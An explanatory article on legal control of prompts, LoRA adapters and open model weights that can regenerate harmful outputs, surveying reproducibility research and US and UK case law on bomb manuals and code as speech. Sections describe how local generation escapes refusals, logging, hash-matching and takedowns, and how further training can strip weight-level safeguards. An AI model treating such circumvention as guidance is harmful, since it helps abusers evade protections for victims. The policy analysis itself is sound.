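# Legal control of the prompts, fine-tunes and model weights that can regenerate harmful outputs

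## How harmful outputs are regenerated from instructions, and the legal terms needed

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, pictures or computer code from a written request. Companies run the best-known models on their own servers, but anyone can download others and run them at home. A person who wants others to have a particular picture or piece of code can therefore send them the request, or a file that alters the model, and each recipient can produce the output on their own machine. If the output is harmful, such as a sexual image of a child, a piece of malware or the design of a weapon, a law against distributing it may not apply, because the sender distributed only the request or the file.

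Governments faced this problem before generative AI existed, with bomb-making manuals, encryption code and files for printing guns. Each of these is a *recipe*, meaning instructions or files that one person passes on so that another can produce something. The *output* is what the recipient produces. The *missing inputs* are whatever the recipient must still supply, such as materials, skill, a printer, a computer or a model. Recipes differ greatly in how much they leave out.

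### From prompt to output

The simplest recipe for an AI model's output is a *prompt*, the text a user gives the model to produce it. The model's response depends on its *weights*, the numbers set during training. SDXL, an image model Stability AI released in 2023, has about 3.5 billion weights.

SDXL is a diffusion model. The software converts the prompt into numbers and fills a grid with random noise. The model then removes the noise over some thirty steps, guided by the prompt, and a decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. A random-number generator produces the noise, and the *seed* is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same noise. A language model instead computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some image models also build pictures token by token.

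To get the same output, the recipient needs the same weights, prompt, seed and settings, such as the number of steps. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way for customers to check that a provider ran the model it advertised, adds the numerical precision of the calculation to this list.

The weights are the bulky part, and many models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machine. A *fine-tune* is a model that someone has trained further for a narrower purpose, or the file that records the further training. It can be as large as a complete model. For example, Jommarn's *FLUX.2 Klein 4B* offers an art-style version of one open-weight image model as a 7.75 GB file. A *LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter* is far smaller because it stores only a correction to the base model's weights. If the model contains a table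 W of 3,000 by 3,000 numbers, the adapter could hold two thin tables, B of 3,000 by 32 and A of 32 by 3,000, and the software would use W + BA in place of W. The adapter would then store 192,000 numbers for that table, while a full fine-tune would store nine million.

Making an adapter takes little data, time or hardware. Barath, in *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B — Yarn Art style LoRA*, describes one that renders subjects as yarn and stitching. Barath trained it on 18 pictures in about 31 minutes, using a single consumer graphics card. Anyone with the same pictures and training settings could make an equivalent adapter in an afternoon, without receiving a copy of the original.

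### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to give a friend a pixel-art picture of a knight. The base model is SDXL, and one copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *stable-diffusion-xl / sd_xl_base_1.0.safetensors*, is 6.94 GB. The style comes from an adapter, nerijs's *pixel-art-xl*, which is 171 MB, about a fortieth of the size of the base. Limbicnation's *Pixel Art Sprite LoRA for FLUX.2-klein-4B* gives a suitable prompt, written for a similar adapter: "pixel art sprite, a brave knight in shining armor, game asset, transparent background". The prompt is 85 bytes, and a message that adds the seed, the settings and the names of the two files is perhaps 300 bytes. The picture, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, takes up about 3 MB before compression. Once the friend has downloaded the two large files, each new picture needs only one short message.

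On the same set-up, the friend's knight will be identical to the sender's, down to the last bit. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image models, including SDXL, and every exact repeat of a run gave identical pixels. Of the 302 SDXL images that they compared across different types of graphics chip (GPU), with the same inputs, none was identical, but the differences were small. The images scored 0.987 on a structural-similarity scale where 1 means identical, and the average pixel value changed by about 1.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, which few viewers would notice. A newer model, FLUX 3 Klein, scored much lower, at 0.699. They did not test SDXL with an adapter loaded, but an adapter only changes some of the numbers that go into the same arithmetic.

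The same instructions can produce different outputs on different chips because computers round as they add. The order of the additions affects the sum, and different chips add in different orders. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Software can also change the result. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the official guidance for a widely used machine-learning library, says identical results are not guaranteed across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* warns that a GPU and an ordinary processor use different random-number generators, so a sender who gives the seed without saying which one generated the noise may have sent instructions that produce a different image.

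Text behaves in much the same way. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that every output matched exactly in 10,000 language-model runs on two machines with the same type of GPU, while a different type produced discrepancies of about one part in ten million in the model's internal scores. Small discrepancies can grow into different texts. Thinking Machines ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the software set always to take the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The outputs differed because the number of requests the server handles together changes the order in which it adds numbers. When the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 outputs were the same. A home user who makes one output at a time does not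 have this problem, so regeneration at home can be more exact than regeneration through a busy commercial service.

Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match when provider and checker share a seed. The checker feeds the provider's own text back into the model and compares one position at a time, so an early mismatch cannot affect later comparisons. The figure therefore doesn't measure how closely a recipient could reproduce the text from the prompt alone, where an early mismatch could change everything after it.

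*Exact regeneration* yields the same bits, while *approximate regeneration* yields an equivalent output. Most harms need only approximate regeneration. Conde and colleagues judged that the altered image was in most cases different but equally valid. The visible failures were in digits and lettering, such as corrupted numbers on a scoreboard. Small errors matter more in a program than in a picture, since one wrong character can break it, but the recipient can test the program and run the prompt again.

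### What enforcement loses when generation is local

On a hosted service, the user types a prompt into a company's website. The company can refuse the prompt and record the attempt. If the user posts the resulting picture, the platform can compare the file with a list of known illegal ones, and a regulator or a victim can demand its removal. All four controls depend on someone other than the user handling the prompt or the picture.

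Refusals are the first safeguard lost when people run a model themselves. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* describes an open-weight image model that runs on a consumer graphics card. On its own hosted services, the company may filter prompts, uploaded images and finished images. It also supplies filters for people who run the model themselves, but for the 4B version (4 billion weights) it only encourages their use. The licence for the larger 9B version requires users to apply filters or manual review, but the company has no direct way to check that they do so on a private machine. Some safeguards are built into the weights, because Black Forest Labs removed known abuse images from the training data and trained the model further to suppress certain outputs. Further training can reverse those measures, and the company recommends this model for fine-tuning.

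Running the model locally also leaves no provider logs, because no prompt reaches a provider. Hugging Face may know who downloaded the weights, but a download record is little evidence of how anyone used them, and it counted 229,349 downloads of the 4B base model in a single month. Hardware isn't much of an obstacle either. *FLUX.2 Klein 4B — browser weights*, by radames, offers a version that runs in a web browser after a download of about 5 GB, or 3.2 GB on a phone. Investigators who seize a user's computer may still find prompts, adapters and pictures on it, but they need a reason to seize it.

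File matching fails because it can detect only copies or near-copies of files already on a list. The simplest kind computes a fingerprint, or hash, from a file's bits and looks it up in the list. Changing one bit gives an entirely different hash, so none of those 302 SDXL images would have matched its counterpart from the other GPU. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes and would probably catch a near-copy at 0.987 similarity if the original were on the list. But the recipient can change the seed to generate a new picture that is on no list. Platforms also can't check a picture that never leaves the recipient's machine.

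Taking a picture down from a website does not stop people who have the prompt and weights from regenerating it, so the natural next step is to take those down too. A prompt of 85 bytes fits in a chat message or on a scrap of paper. Weights are easier to find because they are large and usually hosted on a few well-known sites, and every unaltered copy has the same fingerprint. But a copy can remain after the original is removed. beenga8, in *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B — pinned mirror*, keeps a byte-for-byte duplicate of another Black Forest Labs model in case the original is "moved, gated or withdrawn". The purpose is innocent and the licence allows it, but a copy of a dangerous model would survive a takedown in the same way. Fingerprints also fail to identify altered copies. The browser version by radames stores the same model at lower precision, so its bits differ throughout while its pictures stay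 much the same, and Hugging Face lists 39 such compressed versions.

### Incomplete recipes and general means

A prompt needs a capable model and a computer to run it, and what it can produce depends on the model. The same prompt may yield a useless program from a weak model and a working one from a strong model two years later. A legislator who wants to ban dangerous prompts would therefore have to specify which models to judge them against.

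Weights have the opposite difficulty. To produce an output from them, a user needs only a computer and a prompt, which the user can make up. But the file that can generate the picture of the knight can also generate book covers, birthday cards and whatever else its training allows, so a rule against sharing it burdens all of those uses.

An adapter falls between the two, and its narrow range is some evidence of what its maker wanted. Limbicnation's adapter produces knights, archers, orcs and dragons, all as game sprites. Barath's turns a fox into yarn but leaves a cup of coffee on a table photorealistic, because the 18 training pictures contained nothing similar. Barath's adapter also has no visible effect unless the prompt includes its trigger word. Someone could therefore publish an adapter in one place and its trigger word in another, and neither post would contain the complete instructions.

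### The free-speech tests

Since recipes consist of words, code or numbers, a law against them may be a law against speech. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so Black Forest Labs may refuse any prompt. Courts apply the amendment through a few concepts.

*Coverage* is the question of whether the First Amendment applies to something at all. Rival firms that agree on a price do so in words, yet antitrust law punishes them without any free-speech test. If something isn't covered, a legislature generally needs only a rational reason to regulate it. Coverage was disputed in a case about files for 3D-printing guns before the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

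*Protection* concerns whether the First Amendment, where it applies, defeats a particular law. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Supreme Court treated burning a flag at a protest as expression and held that the First Amendment barred the protester's conviction. Conduct can be covered without being protected. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court assumed that burning a draft card was expressive but upheld the conviction.

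How strict the test is depends largely on whether the law is content-based or content-neutral. A *content-based* law applies because of the subject or message of the speech, like the town sign code in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), which set more generous limits for political signs than for signs giving directions to a church service. A *content-neutral* law applies whatever the message is. The standard example is New York City's requirement that bands at a Central Park stage use the city's own sound equipment and technician, which the Court upheld in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989).

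Content-based laws normally face *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive means. Few laws survive this test. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed it in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Content-neutral laws face *intermediate scrutiny*, which requires that the law serve an important interest without burdening speech substantially more than necessary. The law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned passed this test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

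A *prior restraint* is a rule or order that stops publication before it happens, and courts presume it invalid. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A requirement to get a licence before publishing can also count as a prior restraint, but a penalty imposed after publication does not.

European courts instead apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both Britain and Germany. It lets a state restrict expression if the restriction is set out in law and is necessary in a democratic society for an aim such as preventing crime. That leaves more room for laws against prompts, models and other means of generating harmful outputs, such as Britain's offence of making or possessing an image generator for child sexual abuse material.

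The law could act at several points between the author and the output. The author writes the recipe and publishes it, a website hosts it, and a recipient downloads and keeps it. Somebody supplies the missing inputs, such as a model, a printer or a chemical. The recipient then makes the output and may pass it on. A rule that applies near the end of this chain deals with a definite harm, but enforcing it depends on finding out what happened on a private machine. A rule that applies near the beginning deals with a public act that can be observed, but in the United States that act is often speech.

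## Instructions in plain language: the hydrogen bomb article, the Hit Man manual and bomb-making texts

A prompt is written in ordinary language, so the closest legal comparison is to texts that explain how to do something dangerous. US courts have ruled on only a few such cases, involving, among others, a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, a handbook for contract killers and private lessons in bomb-making. In the last two, the outcome depended on what the author or teacher intended, or knew about the recipient. The hydrogen bomb case was decided on different grounds because a secrecy statute covered the subject.

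### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, had a finished article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The managing editor sent it to the Department of Energy for a check of the technical details. The department replied that a significant part of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In late March the federal trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979), granted a preliminary injunction that barred publication of the secret parts until the case was decided. He believed it was the first prior restraint of its kind in the country's history.

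The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone works it out, even a journalist with no access to government files. The Act makes it an offence to disclose such data "with reason to believe" that it will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage. The government did not have to show that the editors wanted either result, and Warren accepted that they wanted a public debate about nuclear arms.

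Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and a team of scientists. But a medium-sized country might have both, and the article could save it time by helping it avoid dead ends. Parts of the article were already public, but he found no correct public description of the type of design the United States used. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court had suggested that a government could prevent the printing of troop movements in wartime, and Warren compared publishing the article to that. He also reasoned that a later court could correct his mistake if he wrongly silenced the magazine, while a nuclear war would be irreversible.

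The injunction bound only the magazine and the people working for it. While the appeal was pending, other people pieced the design together, and on 16 September 1979 a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a programmer's letter containing much the same ideas. The government then dropped the case because the design was no longer secret. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in one word on 1 October, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* ran the article as its November cover story.

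Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for decisions about classified information. It is weak precedent because no appeals court reviewed it and one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. It would also be hard to extend to prompts. Warren called the Atomic Energy Act a "most vital difference" between this case and the Pentagon Papers, although he added that he would have granted the injunction without it. No comparable US statute makes information about malware or ordinary explosives secret from the moment it is created. If rivals could reconstruct a hydrogen bomb design within months, an order against one person would be unlikely to suppress a short prompt that others might find by trial and error.

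### Urging a crime and helping with one

Most arguments about dangerous speech start from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. Under *Brandenburg*, a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is aimed at causing "imminent lawless action" and will probably cause it.

The test protects a great deal of speech. *United States v. Al-Timimi* (Wynn, 2026) concerns Ali Al-Timimi, a lecturer at an Islamic centre in Virginia. Five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he urged a group of young men to leave the country and train with Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group in Pakistan, and several went. A jury convicted him, and in 2005 the trial judge sentenced him to life in prison. In January 2026 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states,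 threw out all his remaining convictions. The court found that the crimes he urged were not imminent or definite enough, and that he had not helped anyone commit one, according to the summary in Virginia Lawyers Weekly (*Criminal*, 2026).

The *Brandenburg* test was designed for speeches and doesn't suit instructions very well, because a bomb manual may urge nothing at all and its reader may wait a year before acting. On its own, the test would protect nearly every manual. But the First Amendment also doesn't protect *speech integral to criminal conduct*, words that are part of how someone commits a crime. This exception comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice distributor to force it into an agreement that broke a state trade law. The exception covers conspiracy, extortion, solicitation (intentionally asking someone to commit a crime) and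 aiding and abetting, and the crime need not be imminent.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) extended this reasoning to a published book. In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. Horn's ex-husband had hired Perry, who hoped the job would start a murder-for-hire business, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (2013). Perry had prepared using *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page book from Paladin Press that sold about 13,000 copies, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

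Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment barred the claim whatever the facts were. So it *stipulated*, or agreed not to dispute for that ruling, that it had intended the book to help would-be contract killers, had known some would use it, and had assisted Perry. The trial judge sided with Paladin. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, he thought the company could be liable only if it had intended Perry to buy the book and immediately kill these three people.

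The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision, holding that the First Amendment does not bar a civil claim for aiding and abetting against someone whose specific purpose is to help criminals. According to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, the court also found that the book encouraged murder as well as giving exhaustive instructions, and that it made no difference that Paladin had written for a mass audience. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1999, shortly before trial, Paladin's insurer paid the families several million dollars and the company stopped selling the book.

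Paladin's stipulation that it meant to help murderers limits what *Rice* can support, since few publishers will concede that again. The court did say that a jury could have inferred the intent without the stipulation. The opinion's closing passage (forwarded to a cryptography mailing list in Frissell, 1997, *RICE v PALADIN ENTERPRISES*) cites the advertising and says the book was so narrow that it was "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals". A prosecutor could argue the same about a set of prompts sold under a title that advertises a crime. But because Paladin settled, no jury decided whether the book alone proved intent. The court also warned that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew, or could foresee, that someone would misuse the information. Levine, a lawyer whom the Reporters Committee quoted, thought the judges had simply disliked the book.

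The Supreme Court came closer to the question in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had sold noncitizens a bogus route to citizenship through adult adoption, and prosecutors charged him under a law against "encouraging or inducing" illegal immigration. Read literally, those words could cover a grandmother who tells her grandson she hopes he will go through with his plan to overstay his visa. The Court upheld the law, seven to two, by reading it more narrowly. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the law now covers only purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law, where facilitation means helping a lawbreaker with the intent to further the offence. *Hansen* therefore firmly supports laws against intentionally helping with a particular crime, but it does not settle whether a law can punish someone who helps knowingly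 but without that intent.

### Teaching someone to make a bomb

Congress had already gone further for explosives. In 1999 it added subsection 842(p) to title 18 of the United States Code, the main federal criminal statute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) describes it as a ban with two alternative mental states. Both versions cover teaching or demonstrating how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction. They also cover distributing information that pertains, "in whole or in part", to making or using one. The text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* then divides:

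- **Paragraph (2)(A), intent.** The teacher intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. The audience can be anyone.
- **Paragraph (2)(B), knowledge.** The teacher gives the information to a person and knows that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The teacher need not share the aim.

In December 2025 the Fourth Circuit upheld the knowledge version, in one of the first prosecutions under it. Christopher Arthur sold manuals and videos about fighting off government forces. In 2020, after a fatal incident involving one of his customers, FBI agents found 14 live pipe bombs in the customer's house, identical to those in Arthur's manuals. The teaching charge, however, rested on three hours of paid, in-person training that Arthur gave to an FBI informant, not on the manuals. The informant had told Arthur that he wanted to be ready when federal agents returned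 to his house. Arthur was sentenced to 25 years, 20 for the teaching and five for a gun offence.

On appeal Arthur argued that the law was *overbroad*, meaning that it punished so much protected speech by other people that no court should enforce it against anyone. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. Agee, writing for the majority in *United States v. Arthur* (2025), rejected the overbreadth argument and classified the banned teaching as speech integral to crime. If Arthur had given the informant finished explosives, knowing the plan, everyone would call that helping, and Agee saw no real difference in giving him the knowledge to make them. Aiding and abetting normally requires the helper to share the criminal's purpose, but Agee called the gap between sharing that purpose and knowing about it "a distinction without a difference".

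Judge Gregory dissented, writing that every earlier example of speech integral to crime required the speaker's own criminal intent. Speakers know their own intentions but can only guess at their listeners', so cautious people will say less than the law allows. The statute's definitions are also broad enough that courts have treated petrol as an explosive. Gregory gave the example of a physics professor who lectures on combustion after receiving a threatening letter from someone who might attend. He also quoted a 1997 Justice Department report which found that anyone interested could easily get detailed bomb instructions from reference books or the internet. That finding weakens Agee's claim that the pupil could not commit the crime without the lesson. It does less to weaken the comparison with handing over explosives, because giving a would-be killer a common kitchen knife is still help.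 Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction* reported that Arthur's lawyer said he would ask the full court to rehear the case.

Publishing instructions to the world is a harder case, and one is now before the courts. In May 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Jordan Derrick of Missouri, who had posted step-by-step videos on making explosives. The announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Missouri, *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*, alleges that Shamsud-Din Jabbar, who carried out the New Orleans attack of 1 January 2025, downloaded the videos and built devices consistent with them, which failed to detonate. The charge of distributing the information carries up to 20 years, but the announcement does not specify which version of the offence it alleges. AmmoLand's *Dugan Ashley of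 CarniK Con Arrested On Explosives Charges* (2026), on a gun-rights site, predicts that prosecutors will struggle to prove intent, because the videos covered chemistry and never called for violence, and says Derrick is unlikely to have known of Jabbar's plan. The site is partisan, but intent and knowledge are the two mental states in the statute. Prosecutors need to prove only one of them, but Jabbar's use of the videos is not enough to prove either.

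### Britain's offence of having the information

British law can punish people for reading instructions as well as for teaching them. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 the offence has also covered viewing such material over the internet, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove any terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords narrowed the offence to information that is, by its nature, designed to give practical assistance to terrorists, which excludes things like train timetables.

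A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. The Act's examples are journalism, academic research, and having had no reason to believe that the document contained such information. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention curiosity. Once a defendant produces enough evidence of an excuse, section 118 requires the prosecution to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

Section 58 would apply easily to a chatbot's bomb-making answer saved on a phone, since an electronic record counts. Its application to a saved prompt is less certain, because the prompt itself may contain no useful information. Someone who reads an answer from a model running on their own computer is not viewing it over the internet, so the prosecution would need to show that the person made or kept a record, though most chat programs keep one by default.

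### One prompt, two senders

Suppose a prompt makes an open-weight model write accurate instructions for a bomb. Anna sends the prompt to a friend who has told her he plans to attack a federal courthouse. Ben posts it on a public forum, with no particular reader in mind.

Before their states of mind matter, a US prosecutor would have to show that the prompt is information pertaining to the manufacture of an explosive. The words "in whole or in part" help the prosecutor, but the defence could reply that the prompt contains no chemistry and that all the relevant information came from the model. No court has settled this question, which would not arise if Anna had sent the model's answer instead.

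If the prompt does count, Anna is in serious trouble because she knew what her friend intended. The knowledge version applies even if she hoped he would change his mind. The attack need not happen, as Arthur's case involving an informant shows. If it does happen and she meant to help, she is also guilty of aiding and abetting it.

Ben is much safer. Agee suggested, without deciding the point, that the knowledge version covers only information directed to specified people, not information "sent out into the ether". That would leave the intent version, and being aware that a stranger might misuse the prompt is not intent. Prosecutors would have to look for evidence of intent in the post's title, the kind of forum and whatever Ben wrote beside the prompt. He also does not become guilty under the knowledge version if a reader later writes to him about a planned attack. Agee gave the example of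 someone who sends a bomb-making book to ten people and later hears that one of them plans a crime. The sender is not guilty because he finished teaching before he learned of the plan. But if Ben answers that reader's follow-up questions, he is teaching again with knowledge of the planned attack.

So US law treats the private message to one person more severely than the public post, which might reach thousands, because guilt depends on the speaker's state of mind. As a result, these laws do little to stop a dangerous prompt from spreading. In Britain, if the prompt falls within section 58, Anna, Ben and everyone who saved a copy would each need a reasonable excuse.

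Prosecutors have begun to cite chatbot conversations in cases against users. In India, investigators say a man accused in connection with the Red Fort car bombing asked ChatGPT for explosive mixture ratios and ways to build rocket-borne bombs, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026). A US stalking indictment of December 2025 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the defendant but does not accuse OpenAI of wrongdoing, according to FindLaw's *DOJ Indicts Violent Stalker Allegedly Encouraged by ChatGPT*. Neither case tests whether a prompt or a chatbot's answer is an unlawful instruction.

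A case against the company would have to address whether it knew what the user was planning. A firm that serves millions of people rarely knows this unless the user has typed the plan into the conversation, and even then a court would have to decide whether a log that no employee has read counts as knowledge. Gregory pointed out that courts sometimes infer knowledge from deliberate ignorance, which gives prosecutors an argument. They could not use that argument when the user runs the model at home, where the company cannot see the conversation.

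## Encryption source code and the DVD decryption program

A person can read a computer program, as they can a bomb manual, but a machine can also run it. Between 1999 and 2001, three US federal appeals courts considered whether publishing a program was more like printing a manual or handing over a device. Their rulings were more limited than the common summary, "code is speech", suggests. One court withdrew its opinion within months, another never decided whether the regulation being challenged was valid, and the last ruled against the man who had published the program.

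### Source code and object code

*Source code* is the text that programmers write in languages such as C. Before a processor can run it, a program called a compiler has to translate it into *object code*, the 1s and 0s that the processor executes. Experienced programmers can read object code, but only slowly.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quoted an illustration from a declaration by Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT. An ancient method for finding the square root of a number starts with a guess, averages it with the number divided by that guess, and repeats the step with each new average until the answer is good enough. For the square root of 10, a guess of 3 is averaged with 3.333 to give 3.167, and one more round gives 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Abelson wrote the method in the language Lisp, where the averaging step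 is `(average guess (/ x guess))`. Someone who knows Lisp can learn the method from that line, and a computer can use it to calculate the root.

Source code is a recipe that needs two main inputs, a compiler and a computer, which most programmers already have. Object code needs only the computer.

### Bernstein and the licence to publish

The US government restricted exports of encryption because its intelligence agencies rely on reading foreign messages. Until the end of 1996 the State Department classed encryption software as a munition. President Clinton then moved control of non-military encryption software to the Commerce Department, which still required a licence to export it. Posting the software on a website that foreigners could reach counted as export unless the poster took precautions to keep them out. Source code needed a licence if it was exported on a floppy disk, but generally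 not if it was printed on paper.

Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or to pass the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but could not go to court.

Daniel Bernstein ran into these controls as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The government restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a fingerprint that nobody can turn back into the original. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd because a hash function could easily be made into an encryption system, and he wrote a program called Snuffle to prove it. He wanted to publish it in three forms: a mathematical paper, C source code that filled less than four printed pages, and English instructions that translated the code almost word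 for word. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and dropped its claim to the paper only after he sued.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion relied on sworn statements from cryptographers that they used source code to set out their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The government had offered no evidence to the contrary. Fletcher compared this practice to mathematicians' use of equations. Since the code was expression, the majority held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint. They struck it down because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no judicial review of their decisions.

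The government had argued that source code differs from blueprints and how-to manuals because it can control a computer without telling the user anything. Fletcher replied that a computer can't use source code until someone compiles it. Snuffle was also far from finished, because Bernstein had left out the hash function it needed to encrypt anything. She also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could remove constitutional protection. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that the government could not then claim the power to license speech. She thought the English instructions were, if anything, closer to the core of the First Amendment than the code was.

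Fletcher kept the ruling narrow. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive, expressed no opinion on object code, and did not decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny. She objected to this licensing system in particular, so one with clear criteria, short deadlines and access to a court might have survived.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to communicate, but he thought most people who obtained encryption code wanted it only to encrypt their messages. The rules also covered encryption hardware, which suggested to him that they were aimed at what the technology did. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were invalid as applied to him, but not that they were invalid for everyone.

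In September 1999 a majority of the active judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit voted for a rehearing before a larger panel, and the order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion. The rehearing never took place, because the government changed the rules first. Other courts can still use Fletcher's reasoning, but none has to follow it.

### Junger's course website

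Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western, taught a course on computers and the law. He wanted to post some encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department how it classified them, and officials told him that four of his five programs came under the export licensing rules. They said he could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version if it contained the controlled software.

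Distinguishing between print and disk makes little sense as a way to limit what a reader might learn, because the words are the same in both. It makes more sense as an attempt to leave the recipient some work to do, though that work was slight, since anyone could type in the four pages of Snuffle in an evening.

The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled for the government. He reasoned that encryption source code carries out encryption rather than merely describing it, much like dedicated hardware. A panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed him in April 2000 in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most of the public can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming.

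This ruling was broader than Fletcher's because Martin's reasoning applied to source code in general, while hers relied on how cryptographers used their code. But when Martin wrote that the First Amendment "protected" source code, he was deciding only what this reference calls coverage. He treated the lawfulness of the export rules as a separate question, in which the program's function would count. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harms it feared were real and that the rules would reduce them. Martin accepted that national security could outweigh the interest in free exchange, but found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case.

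The Sixth Circuit didn't apply the test itself. The Commerce Department had amended its rules in January 2000, after the judges heard the case, so they sent it back to the trial court, which would first have to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules as a whole. The ruling established that source code was speech but left open whether Junger had a right to post his programs without a licence.

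### The DVD decryption program

The third case involved a completed program that anyone could use. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans trafficking in tools that get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work. The ban covers a tool if someone designed it mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the distributor markets it for that purpose. The Act makes exceptions for some encryption research and for reverse engineering done solely to make programs work together.

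Film studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS. Licensed players contained the secret keys, which their makers had to keep confidential. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse-engineered a licensed software player and extracted what they needed to decrypt DVDs. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that decrypted a DVD and let the user copy the film to a hard drive. He was apparently trying to make a player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one.

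Eric Corley published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly* and ran its website. In November 1999 he posted an article there about the DVD decryption program DeCSS, with the source and object code at the end. He later testified that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him. When the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, ordered him to take the program down, Corley complied but kept linking to other sites that had it, which he called "electronic civil disobedience". Kaplan then banned the links too.

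In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld both bans. Judge Jon Newman agreed with Corley that programs can be speech. A recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven, and a program can be speech even though it calls for a computer. But a cook has to understand a recipe, make decisions and do the work, while a program can produce its result after a single click. Newman therefore treated code as having a speech part and a non-speech part.

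The studios won because the Act applied to the non-speech part of DeCSS, its ability to make a computer unlock a DVD, regardless of what a human reader might learn from the code. Newman compared the Act to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them. The ban was therefore content-neutral and faced only intermediate scrutiny. That test does not require the least restrictive method, so the government could ban the program even though it could have punished only the people who copied films. Corley also had not suggested any milder measure that would prevent instant worldwide distribution.

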